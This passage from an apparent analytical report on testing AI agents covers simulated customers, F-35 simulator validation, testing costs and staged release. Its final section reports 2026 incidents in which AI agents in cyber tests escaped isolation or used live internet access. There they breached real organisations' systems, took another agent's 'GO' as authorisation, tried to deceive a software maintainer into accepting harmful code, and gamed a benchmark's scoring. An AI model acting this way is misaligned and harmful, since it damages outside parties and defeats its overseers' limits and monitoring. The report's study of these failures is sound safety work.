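D1 to D4 compare how simulated and real customers write, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. Eval measures how closely their ratings of the agent agree. The score for each behaviour in D1 to D4 is 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), where *M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the human one. For example, GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares outcomes. Researchers group the tasks by difficulty, find the gap between simulated and human success rates in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more tasks.

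The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, well below the 92.7 that groups of people scored when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within the GPT series.

The index is less useful for choosing a simulator, because it mixes things that matter for different decisions. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4o (73.5 against 71.2), but its calibration error was also higher (0.172 against 0.096). Separate groups of people differed from each other by 0.081, so GPT-4o was nearly as good as another group of people for estimating success rates on these tasks, despite its exaggerated manners. An airline that wanted to know how customers would feel about the agent would learn more from the ratings, on which all the simulators did much worse than people.

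Telling a simulator to be less polite is also not enough to make it behave like a person. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of its messages that showed politeness fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

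The benchmark's scoring needs validating too. Participants considered their task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic scoring marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Participants are not always right, since a customer can be happy with a refund of the wrong amount, but an agent's score clearly does not measure customer satisfaction.

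### Which users?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o. They first ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%, for a total of 18 tasks with an average simulated success rate of 50%.

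| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average nearly matched the real one (50% against 50.6%). The calibration error was 11.7 points, so the match was partly luck, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

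Some of the error at the extremes probably comes from the method, because the tasks were sorted by their simulated success rates in the same five runs used to measure those rates. A task with a true success rate of 20% will have no successes in five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Running the same simulator again would probably have produced a few successes on the "0%" tasks. The 21-point gap on the 60% tasks is harder to explain this way.

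The difference between the two American dialects remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Success did not differ significantly between countries. A company could therefore validate its simulated customers on one group of users, get an excellent result, and badly overestimate how well the agent will serve another group.

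Responsibility for the failures also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, the agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. With people, the agent alone was responsible for only 24.5% and the customer alone for 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution and probably neglect misunderstandings with customers. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment were similarly a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard.

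However, the people in these experiments were also role-playing. A participant who overlooks a line of the written instructions fails the task, whereas a real customer normally knows what they want. Some of the human failures may come from the role-play, so even a perfect match with these participants would not guarantee a match with real customers.

Neither study checked whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because the people in each study talked to only one agent. This matters because companies and researchers often use these benchmarks to compare agents, and the rankings may depend on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Rankings would stay the same if every agent gained nine points, but nobody has shown that they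 would.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* suggests using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is sensible, but a small set can confirm only large differences between agents. The whole study had 495 human conversations, but testers would need about 2,100 independent ones with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point gap between agents A and B in the invented example, at the usual 5% significance level.

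### The F-35 simulator

The F-35 is a crewed stealth fighter, not an AI system, but its simulator went through an unusually long public argument about whether it was good enough. The Pentagon needed the simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, because its open-air ranges could not supply the most modern air defences in realistic numbers. Testers flew 89 missions in the open air and planned another 64 in the simulator, 42% of the total. Of the 64, 11 were to defend against aircraft, 22 were to defend against cruise missiles, and 31 were to combine attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

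In the F-35 simulator, pilots fly from mock cockpits. The aircraft's own mission software runs inside a digital model called "F-35 In-A-Box", surrounded by models of other weapons and of enemy systems. The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, required the team to complete verification, validation and accreditation before the missions could count. According to DOT&E's 2021 programme review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, this meant comparing the simulator with flight-test data, both for individual components and for the whole system.

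The simulator's data is less noisy than data from flight tests, according to GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech that helped with the analysis. The two will therefore never match exactly, so analysts have to judge which differences would matter on a mission. They examined individual aircraft systems and sensor fusion, the software that combines what different sensors detect. DOT&E reported that, by October 2022, 74% of the component packages looked likely to pass. The team was then working on whether the models interacted correctly, which checks on individual components cannot establish.

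A government team took over the simulator project from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017. It had underestimated the work, and the schedule slipped by nearly a year every year until 2021. In August 2020, the programme office concluded that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35 and could not be used until it was fixed, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021). In late 2022, the operational testers joined the validation team and took over management of the project. AFOTEC, the Air Force's test centre, later reported that this sped up the work. A committee accredited the simulator on 1 September 2023, and pilots finished all 64 missions by 21 September.

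The delay held up the decision to start full-rate production, which the Pentagon had planned for December 2019 but made in March 2024. Defense One (2024) attributes the late decision to both the simulator and the COVID-19 pandemic. The wait also delayed preparations for testing the aircraft's next upgrades.

Refusing to use the simulator in 2020 seems right, because the results would have described an aircraft somewhat different from the F-35. But strict validation protects a buyer much better if the buyer waits for the test results before buying. Manufacturers had already built more than 900 F-35s when the simulated missions ended, according to Breaking Defense (2023), so the tests came too late to inform the decision to build any of those.

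The committee accredited the simulator "with limitations", and DOT&E counted 65 remaining deficiencies, including some in the models of the F-35, the battlefield and the enemy. DOT&E reviewed the measures for dealing with them and judged that the tests would be adequate. That may well have been reasonable, since a deficiency in one model might not affect the missions that matter. But accreditation shows only that responsible officials accepted the errors, which may still have been large. The mission results are classified, so outsiders cannot check how much the deficiencies mattered.

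The approval also did not cover later versions of the aircraft's software. New software needs a new digital model, which the team must also validate. In 2024, DOT&E expected accreditation for the next version in fiscal 2026. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* gave the expected date as early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. AI developers replace their models far more often than that.

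### The circularity problem

Flight tests could show whether the simulated F-35 flew and sensed like the real one, but not whether the 64 simulated missions as a whole were realistic, because those missions used threats that the test ranges did not have. The lack of those threats was also a major reason the Pentagon needed a simulator.

The same circularity affects any simulation of a war or a major cyberattack. Testers most need to simulate conditions that are rare, dangerous or still to come, but these have the least data for validation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulator predicts that hospital networks will withstand half of all major attacks, and that the only three such attacks on record all succeeded. If the simulator is exactly right, three attacks would all succeed one time in eight. If networks actually withstand only 10% of attacks, all three would succeed about 73%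 of the time. The recorded attacks fit the lower estimate better, but three cases are far too few to establish which estimate is right.

Military opponents also keep changing and hide what they can do. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. Using a physical copy of an enemy radar doesn't always solve the problem, because if engineers build the copy and the computer model from the same intelligence estimate, the two may agree and both be wrong.

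Testers can check the parts of a simulation separately. They can measure a missile's turns or a radar's range without a war, and the F-35 team could test many of its component models against ordinary flights. A simulation made of well-tested parts deserves more trust than one made of guesses. But testers still need to know whether the parts combine correctly, which is the same difficulty they have with the real system. For example, accurate models of a missile, a radar and a pilot do not show what the pilot will do when 20 missiles appear at once.

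Exercises help show whether a test environment predicts real outcomes because they include real equipment and people who react to each other. The US armed forces fit aircraft with instruments that track a mock battle, calculate in real time whether each simulated shot would have hit, and remove the losers from the fight. Schmidt (2024), then the Pentagon's test director, told Congress that data from this system are essential for validating the simulator. Large exercises do not always supply these data. Testers of a later F-35 software version joined exercises in Alaska and over the Pacific, but the instruments were unavailable, which limited what they could learn.

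An exercise is the most convincing check on a simulator when the simulation team writes down its predictions beforehand, because it is easy to find settings that reproduce a known result. Exercises can also reveal real weaknesses. For example, the Patriot batteries' identification equipment had performed poorly in training before it contributed to the friendly-fire losses of 2003. But pilots in an exercise know that nobody is trying to kill them, and the people playing the enemy follow safety rules. A simulator that predicts exercises well may therefore rely on patterns of behavior specific to exercises.

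Testers can also choose questions that depend less on the unknown facts. If simulated enemy missiles are a little too slow, the simulator will underestimate losses. It may still show correctly which of two software versions loses fewer aircraft, because the error affects both versions and partly cancels out. The comparison fails if one version is good only against slow missiles. Repeating it with several plausible missile speeds would reveal that problem, but not a weakness against a kind of missile the team hadn't thought to include.

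Finally, testers can state the limits of use and keep their claims within them. A report might conclude that a particular software version defeats a particular set of defences, as intelligence agencies described them in a given year, so the next team knows when to repeat the work. Stating the limits does not make the excluded conditions any less likely. For example, the F-35 simulator does not yet adequately represent advanced cyberattacks on friendly forces, which DOT&E wants it to include. A commander deciding whether to send the aircraft against an enemy expected to combine such attacks with missiles cannot get an answer from the 64 missions.

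## Cost, time and capacity

A test result holds for particular versions and conditions, so when these change, somebody has to pay to repeat at least part of the test. Computing is often the smallest cost of a coupled test.

### What testers pay for

A realistic environment has to be built before testing can start, which can be slow. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the F-35 simulator ran years late. Testers can spread the expense by sharing an environment. The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on The Last Ones instead of building its own range, which also made the result easy to compare with those of other models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5.

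Testers must also return everything to its starting state between runs. On a cyber range they can restore saved copies of the machines, but an aircraft needs fuel, maintenance and a rested crew before it can fly again.

Skilled human defenders are expensive, and they learn from repeated runs. The commentator Bowley, citing AISI's paper, reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones took around ten hours and cost about $80. A human defender would need 3,000 hours to sit through 300 runs of that length, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work. Long before the end, the defender would know the attacker's habits, so the later runs would no longer test the same conditions as the earlier ones.

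Long runs also tie up the environment. Eleven runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours would occupy a single copy of the range for nearly three weeks. Testers can run several copies of a virtual network at once, but they can't do this when the test environment is a squadron.

After testing, someone has to find out what happened in each run. Language models can read the records at low cost, but Richard and colleagues give reasons for caution. In the first benchmark to compare language-model judges with expert annotators, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, researchers altered an agent's written reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider automated judges better suited to exploring and sorting records than to certifying a system, so people still have to read the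 records on which a decision depends.

### The price of a long run

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, isolated hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI, allowed 1,000 turns per run. It paid under $1 for easy challenges and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

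Ranges cost more per attempt. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for a 100-million-token run, which costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with Opus would cost about $850. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used 71 isolated tasks with five attempts at each, which would cost about $3,550 per model, or $10 per attempt, at AISI's average price. Both totals are small compared with five months of specialists' salaries.

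Testers can save money by stopping runs early, but they may underestimate the model. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five percentage points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

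The benefit of a longer run depends on the task. On the 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit, as were three of the five models on The Last Ones. But on a set of software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. A tester can plot success against tokens to see where using more tokens stops helping.

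Irregular proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As runs are allowed to go on longer, this figure first falls because more of them succeed, then rises because runs that won't succeed keep adding to the cost. It is a good guide to what an attack would cost an attacker trying to minimize spending. It is less suitable for deciding how dangerous a model could be, because a government might pay ten times the lowest price.

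AISI has also cut back on repeat runs. For its April 2026 results on The Last Ones, it ran three older models 15 times each up to 10 million tokens, but continued only five runs per model to 100 million. Five runs are enough to show roughly how far a model gets but too few to rule much out, since a model that fails all five could still have a true success rate of 45%. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* kept costs down by limiting each task to two hours and 150 or 500 steps. Its tasks are smaller than AISI's range, but an agent that needed ten hours for one of them would have failed it.

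### Every pair but not every combination

Suppose a system has ten components, each with three possible settings, such as three versions of a database or three kinds of customer. Testing every combination would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, but 15 well-chosen runs are enough to test every pair of settings. There are 405 such pairs (45 ways to choose two components, times nine ways to set them), and each run covers 45 of them.

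A pairwise test could have caught the booking failure that involved an overnight flight and a hotel agent that misread the travel date, if someone had listed overnight flights as a setting. It could miss a failure that needs three conditions. For example, the employee might lose the room only if the flight is overnight, the hotel cancels no-shows and nobody has paid in advance. Ten components have 3,240 three-way combinations of settings, and 15 runs can cover at most 1,800 of them.

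Pairwise testing also often misses intermittent failures. If a pair of settings causes a failure one time in ten, a single run will probably not show it. Repeating the whole set of 15 runs 30 times would give about a 96% chance of seeing the failure at least once, but would take 450 runs.

Testers may not be able to list all the settings for an AI agent, because a message that another agent composes on the spot can't be reduced to three settings in advance. Richard and colleagues add that compact test sets become harder to construct as more factors interact, especially when some combinations are impossible in practice.

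### What clean runs can prove

Instead of trying to cover every condition, testers can draw conditions at random from the expected mix and count failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the runs are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Three hundred runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is under 0.1%. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The tester then needs around 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back under 1%.

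The table shows what these numbers would mean on a range like The Last Ones, at $85 and ten hours per run.

| Runs | Purpose | Model costs | Time on one copy of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Cover every pair of settings once | $1,275 | 6 days |
| 300 | Support "under 1%" | $25,500 | 4 months |
| 3,000 | Support "under 0.1%" | $255,000 | 3.4 years |
| 59,049 | Cover every combination once | $5 million | 67 years |

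A large laboratory could afford 3,000 runs if it had enough copies of the range. But the X-62A made only 21 live flights in about ten months. At that pace, 3,000 flights would take more than a century, so nobody will demonstrate a 0.1% failure rate for an AI pilot by repeatedly flying the same version.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the runs are independent. If a tester runs each of ten randomly chosen scenarios 30 times, and the outcome depends only on the scenario, 300 runs without a failure amount to just ten independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26%. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

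The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test, which an attacker can change. An attacker who finds the one situation in a thousand in which a defensive agent fails can create that situation every time.

### Ranges, targets and staff

Developers of military systems often lack places to test them. Companies have waited 12 to 18 months for time on a US Army range, according to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll in DefenseScoop's *Army attempting to cut tech-testing wait times down to 30 days* (2026). In August 2026, the Army opened four ranges in the United States and helped open one in Morocco to firms developing drones, missiles and defences against them. Driscoll promised access within 30 days of a request. Firms can apply even without a military contract, according to *Army opens test ranges to small companies* (Toropin, 2026).

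*US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Air Force announced in October that it also planned to open its ranges to approved defence companies, and that it is working with the Army to do so. *Need range time?* (Myers, 2026) reports that by November, officials were saying companies' waiting times had already fallen sharply.

Easier booking will help firms that were delayed by paperwork, but it adds little space at the test ranges. Capacity is limited, so a request does not guarantee a particular place or date, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026). The Army also planned a week of electronic interference modeled on conditions in Ukraine, to be held at Camp Grayling in Michigan that September, and expected to repeat it every quarter. Such conditions are expensive for a company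 to recreate, so sharing them makes sense. However, a firm that updates its software every month could test only every third version there.

Many tests also need stand-ins for enemy forces. DOT&E reported in its review for fiscal 2025 that the Army no longer had fighter aircraft for air-defence tests and needed to borrow them from other services. The Navy needed a moving target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine. The airspace over the test ranges had also become too small for modern weapons.

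Replacing test equipment is slow and expensive. Two ships that collect data on missile tests are near the end of their lives, and Congress provided $530 million in fiscal 2025 towards replacing them. The money covers one ship and part of the cost of its radar and of the second ship. The Pentagon expects the new ships to be fully ready in fiscal 2030 and 2031.

DOT&E also wanted more cyber *red teams*, the specialists who play attackers, and more testers who understand software integration and data analysis well enough to measure the risks of AI. It was under orders to halve its own staff, and it planned to study what expertise recent cuts had removed from the department's test workforce. A test office has an incentive to ask for more resources, and DOT&E gave a cost only for the ships, so it is hard to tell which of these gaps would be the best use of additional money.

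The Defense Science Board, an outside panel, had already reached similar conclusions. Its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress had requested, called for continuous testing and said this would require modern infrastructure and a trained workforce. The board also observed that people learn a lot about a system's performance after its formal tests end, and it recommended extending testing into training and operations. This could also save money, because armed forces already pay for the aircraft, crews and opponents in a training exercise.

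### When evidence expires

Software teams usually tie a test result to a release and test again at the next one, but an AI agent can change between releases. Richard and colleagues point out that new prompts, tools, operating rules or memories can alter its behaviour while the model stays the same. For example, AISI found that more explicit wording in the prompt nearly stopped GPT-6 Astra from attacking targets outside the exercise.

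Memory is the most awkward case because it changes without anyone deciding to change it. Richard and colleagues imagine a military system that keeps track of an operation as officers come and go. It gives each new officer its own inferences along with observations, and the officer cannot tell them apart. After some weeks, the system's behaviour may depend heavily on inferences that did not exist when testers examined it. The version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. If the memory were frozen, the earlier test results would still apply, but the system could no longer keep track of the operation.

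Retesting after every update is affordable for some systems and impractical for others. Suppose a supplier updates a model six times a year and the buyer wants 300 clean range runs each time. At the prices above, that would cost $153,000 a year and occupy two copies of the range around the clock. If the buyer also changed the prompt every week and wanted another 300 clean runs each time, the yearly cost would rise to about $1.3 million and the testing would need 18 copies. If the buyer had to wait 12 months for a physical range, the supplier would have updated the model six times before the first test began.

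Testers can try a smaller retest that checks only whether the new version is worse. This works for detecting large increases in the failure rate, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 runs of each version.

A cheaper method is replay, in which testers record everything that the tools and other parts send to an agent during a run, then give the next version the same responses. Richard and colleagues recommend this for reproducing and diagnosing failures, but note that it covers only the recorded interactions. If the new version sends a different request, the recording has no suitable response. Testers who replay traffic to a driving planner have the same problem once the car leaves its recorded path.

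Researchers have tested the effect of memory by changing what an agent remembers while keeping its tools and surroundings fixed, and comparing the results with those of an agent without memory. Testers could use this method to find out whether an agent's memories affect its behaviour enough to justify a longer test.

A sensible schedule is to rerun cheap isolated tests after every change and save tests of the connected system for changes that affect how the parts work together. But those changes can be hard to identify. For example, a new prompt that shortens an agent's messages may look harmless but remove details that another agent needs.

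### Releasing slowly instead of testing more

Given these costs, a buyer could reasonably spend most of the budget on isolated tests, then release the system to a few users and watch closely before expanding. The limited release would provide the realistic conditions that the isolated tests lacked. At AISI's average price, the $25,500 for 300 range runs would pay for about 2,550 isolated runs, enough for five attempts at each of 510 different tasks.

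This argument is strong for an airline's booking agent. If the airline receives 100,000 calls a month and gives the agent 1% of them, it will have 1,000 conversations with real customers by the end of the month. That is about twice as many as in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, where people played the customers. The airline doesn't have to validate a simulated customer or guess the right mix of requests. Monitoring also continues after each update, so the evidence can stay current.

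The expected loss during such a trial is

*n* × *p* × *L*,

where *n* is the number of uses before someone notices a fault and stops it, *p* is the failure rate and *L* is the average loss per failure. With 1,000 calls, a 1% failure rate and a $200 refund lost each time, the airline would lose $2,000. It would be silly to spend $25,500 on tests to prevent that. If each failure cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $10 million, and the tests would be a bargain if they had a fair chance of finding the fault.

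Some losses do not belong in this formula. A single mistake by a Patriot battery can kill a friendly aircrew, and limiting the first release to one battery would not protect the aircraft flying past it. The people who bear the risk may also have had no say in the trial.

Staged release requires an operator who can withdraw the system. AISI notes that anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer therefore cannot recall the copies after discovering a dangerous ability. The developer can stage access before publishing the model, but publishing it gives everyone access at once.

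The early stages must also resemble the later ones. An air-defence system could work perfectly through ten years of peace before facing its first mass attack, when failure would matter most. Someone also has to notice the failures, and a missing refund is easier to notice than an option that a planning tool left out. Richard and colleagues found that methods for monitoring agents' behaviour are less mature than methods for monitoring their input data, so a plan may rely on monitoring methods that nobody has built yet.

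These objections are convincing for dangerous systems, but coupled tests are still not enough. If an air-defence system had passed 3,000 clean tests, its error rate per sortie could still be as high as 0.1%. Over the 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 Iraq war, that would mean about 41 friendly aircraft misidentified. Lowering that upper bound to one mistake in the whole war would take 123,000 clean, independent tests, more than any exercise will provide. The system would also need either a smaller role or limits on what it may do by itself, which testers can check separately.

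The choice therefore depends mainly on whether a failure can be undone, how quickly someone will notice it, and whether the operator can stop the system before it fails again. The airline is well placed on all three counts, but a hospital is in a more difficult position. The Kenyan trial of a clinical assistant was defensible as a controlled release because clinicians could ignore bad advice and researchers followed up the patients, but it was too small to detect a modest benefit.

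Gradual release is less informative when a system faces attackers, because a capable attacker may ignore a small trial and wait for the full system. A company can first let a defensive agent recommend actions without carrying them out. This avoids the risk of the agent locking out customers, but the trial then can't show how attackers and staff would respond to the agent's actions.

When a model changes faster than anyone can test it, an airline can accept test results for an old version of its booking agent and rely on monitoring. The operator of an air-defence system would do better to refuse updates until the tests are finished, even though its crews would have to wait for the improvements.

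## When a realistic cyber test reaches real systems

The agent in a realistic cyber test runs real software, and a command that works on a copy of a company's server works just as well on the real one. Only the boundary around the test stops the agent's commands from reaching real systems. By contrast, a driving planner that crashes in a simulator damages nothing, because the simulated car cannot leave the simulator.

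Testers have good reasons to loosen that boundary. Attackers download tools and research their targets online, so an agent without internet access may look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some scenarios are less realistic without controlled internet access. Lifelike company names, documents and websites also make a test more informative. Testers usually also switch off the filters that block attacks. But each of these choices makes it easier for an agent to harm someone outside the test. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that agents had acted against real people or organisations during their tests.

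### How the agents got to real systems

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first case on 21 July. It had meant to isolate its models from the internet while they attempted a difficult hacking benchmark. The models got past the isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they searched for the benchmark's answers.

The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, so one run could influence another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which the first agent took as authorisation.

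Anthropic then searched its own cyber tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access on, so they did not have to break out of the test environment. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had done the same in a test with Irregular.

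AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because, according to its *Incident Report*, they needed it to download tools and to work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a real software maintainer into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

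### Why the counts are not failure rates

Anthropic and AISI both published counts, which look very different.

| | Anthropic's July review | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 141,006 | 122 |
| Kind of runs | Many cyber tests in which a model could have reached the internet | One exercise on two ranges, with internet access on |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any action outside the scope of the test |
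| Result | 3 incidents in 6 runs | 19 actions in 10 runs |
| Share of runs | 0.004% | 8.2% |

AISI's share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two measure different things. AISI counted unsuccessful attempts and actions such as registering accounts with outside services, while Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into a real system. Anthropic's total also depends on how widely it searched. In August, it found transcripts that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. This lowered the rate to about one in 69 million because there were more transcripts in the count, not because the models had become safer.

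AISI's 8.2% is an average over models with very different results. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs combined. The runs also influenced each other, because later agents found and reused things that earlier ones had left online. GPT-5.6 Sol's one unsanctioned run partly involved such reuse. The ten runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent failures would be.

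Neither figure estimates how often agents would attack outsiders in ordinary use, where the filters are on and few users ask for an attack.

### Did realism mislead the models?

Cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so a convincing target is not clear evidence that the target is real. Anthropic made this point in July to defend its models, which had treated real systems as part of an exercise after Anthropic told them something false in an environment where the truth was hard to recognise. Mythos 5 took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as a sign that the scene was staged. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. The harness is the software that runs the test.

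In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this defence. It showed Mythos 5 the responses from the model's own run one at a time, without the history, and the model classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with changes. When the model was about to commit to its plan, extra evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target was real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the extra evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

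Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company's website in about 69% of replays, and further evidence that the business was real barely changed this. Telling the model what was allowed evidently had more effect. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read material without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator cut the figure to zero.

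In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

The exact percentages are uncertain because these experiments used edited transcripts and language models graded the results. The comparisons between conditions are more convincing because the same graders judged each condition. Lifelike details probably made the first mistake easy to make, but they don't explain well why a model continued for hours as evidence of the mistake accumulated.

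### Operational error, model behaviour or both

Irregular says the incident in its environment shows nothing particularly notable about any specific model, because the real website was poorly protected and most leading models could have exploited it. That is reasonable as a claim about ability, but less so about behaviour. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could not be solved within its stated scope and gave it to several models. Although the environment was equally tempting for all of them, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

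The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated programming tasks that an agent could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic thinks it contributed to the problem by leaving some alignment training out of Mythos 5, which it did partly because employees found the model more usable without it.

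OpenAI blames both its models and its own precautions. The models cheated, persisted with tasks that looked impossible and accepted goals from each other. OpenAI also had not run its usual monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed the case independently. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had a way to cheat that worked throughout the benchmark, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to OpenAI, this did not help them, because its scoring did not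 include the check they were trying to satisfy. The review supports the view that the models' behaviour was part of the problem. However, its three investigators were on OpenAI's premises for a total of only six days, and it mostly covered a single week in July (beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)).

Anthropic has agreed to a longer review by METR, which will initially last eight weeks and give METR access to transcripts and staff. METR also runs such tests itself, and in August it reported that a first scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders during its tests (METR, 2026).

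AISI investigated its own incident a second time. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic still disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were better at recognising a test.

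The "both" reading fits the evidence best. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the operational error determined whether outsiders were affected. But isolating test environments protects people only from agents in tests. A company that gives the same model a long task on its own network is still exposed to the model's behaviour.

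### What testers changed and what it costs

The most direct change was to restrict internet access. Such access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests, but AISI now requires testers to justify it each time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI is also building finer network controls into its ranges. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with the filters reduced. They must use a sealed environment by default and check that it is sealed before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

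Isolation makes some cyber tests much less realistic than others. An exercise that starts inside a company network loses little realism if the testers supply the necessary tools in advance. A test of whether an agent can research a company from outside loses much more, because the testers have to invent everything the agent might find. They may also leave out something a real attacker would have used, and then a failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability.

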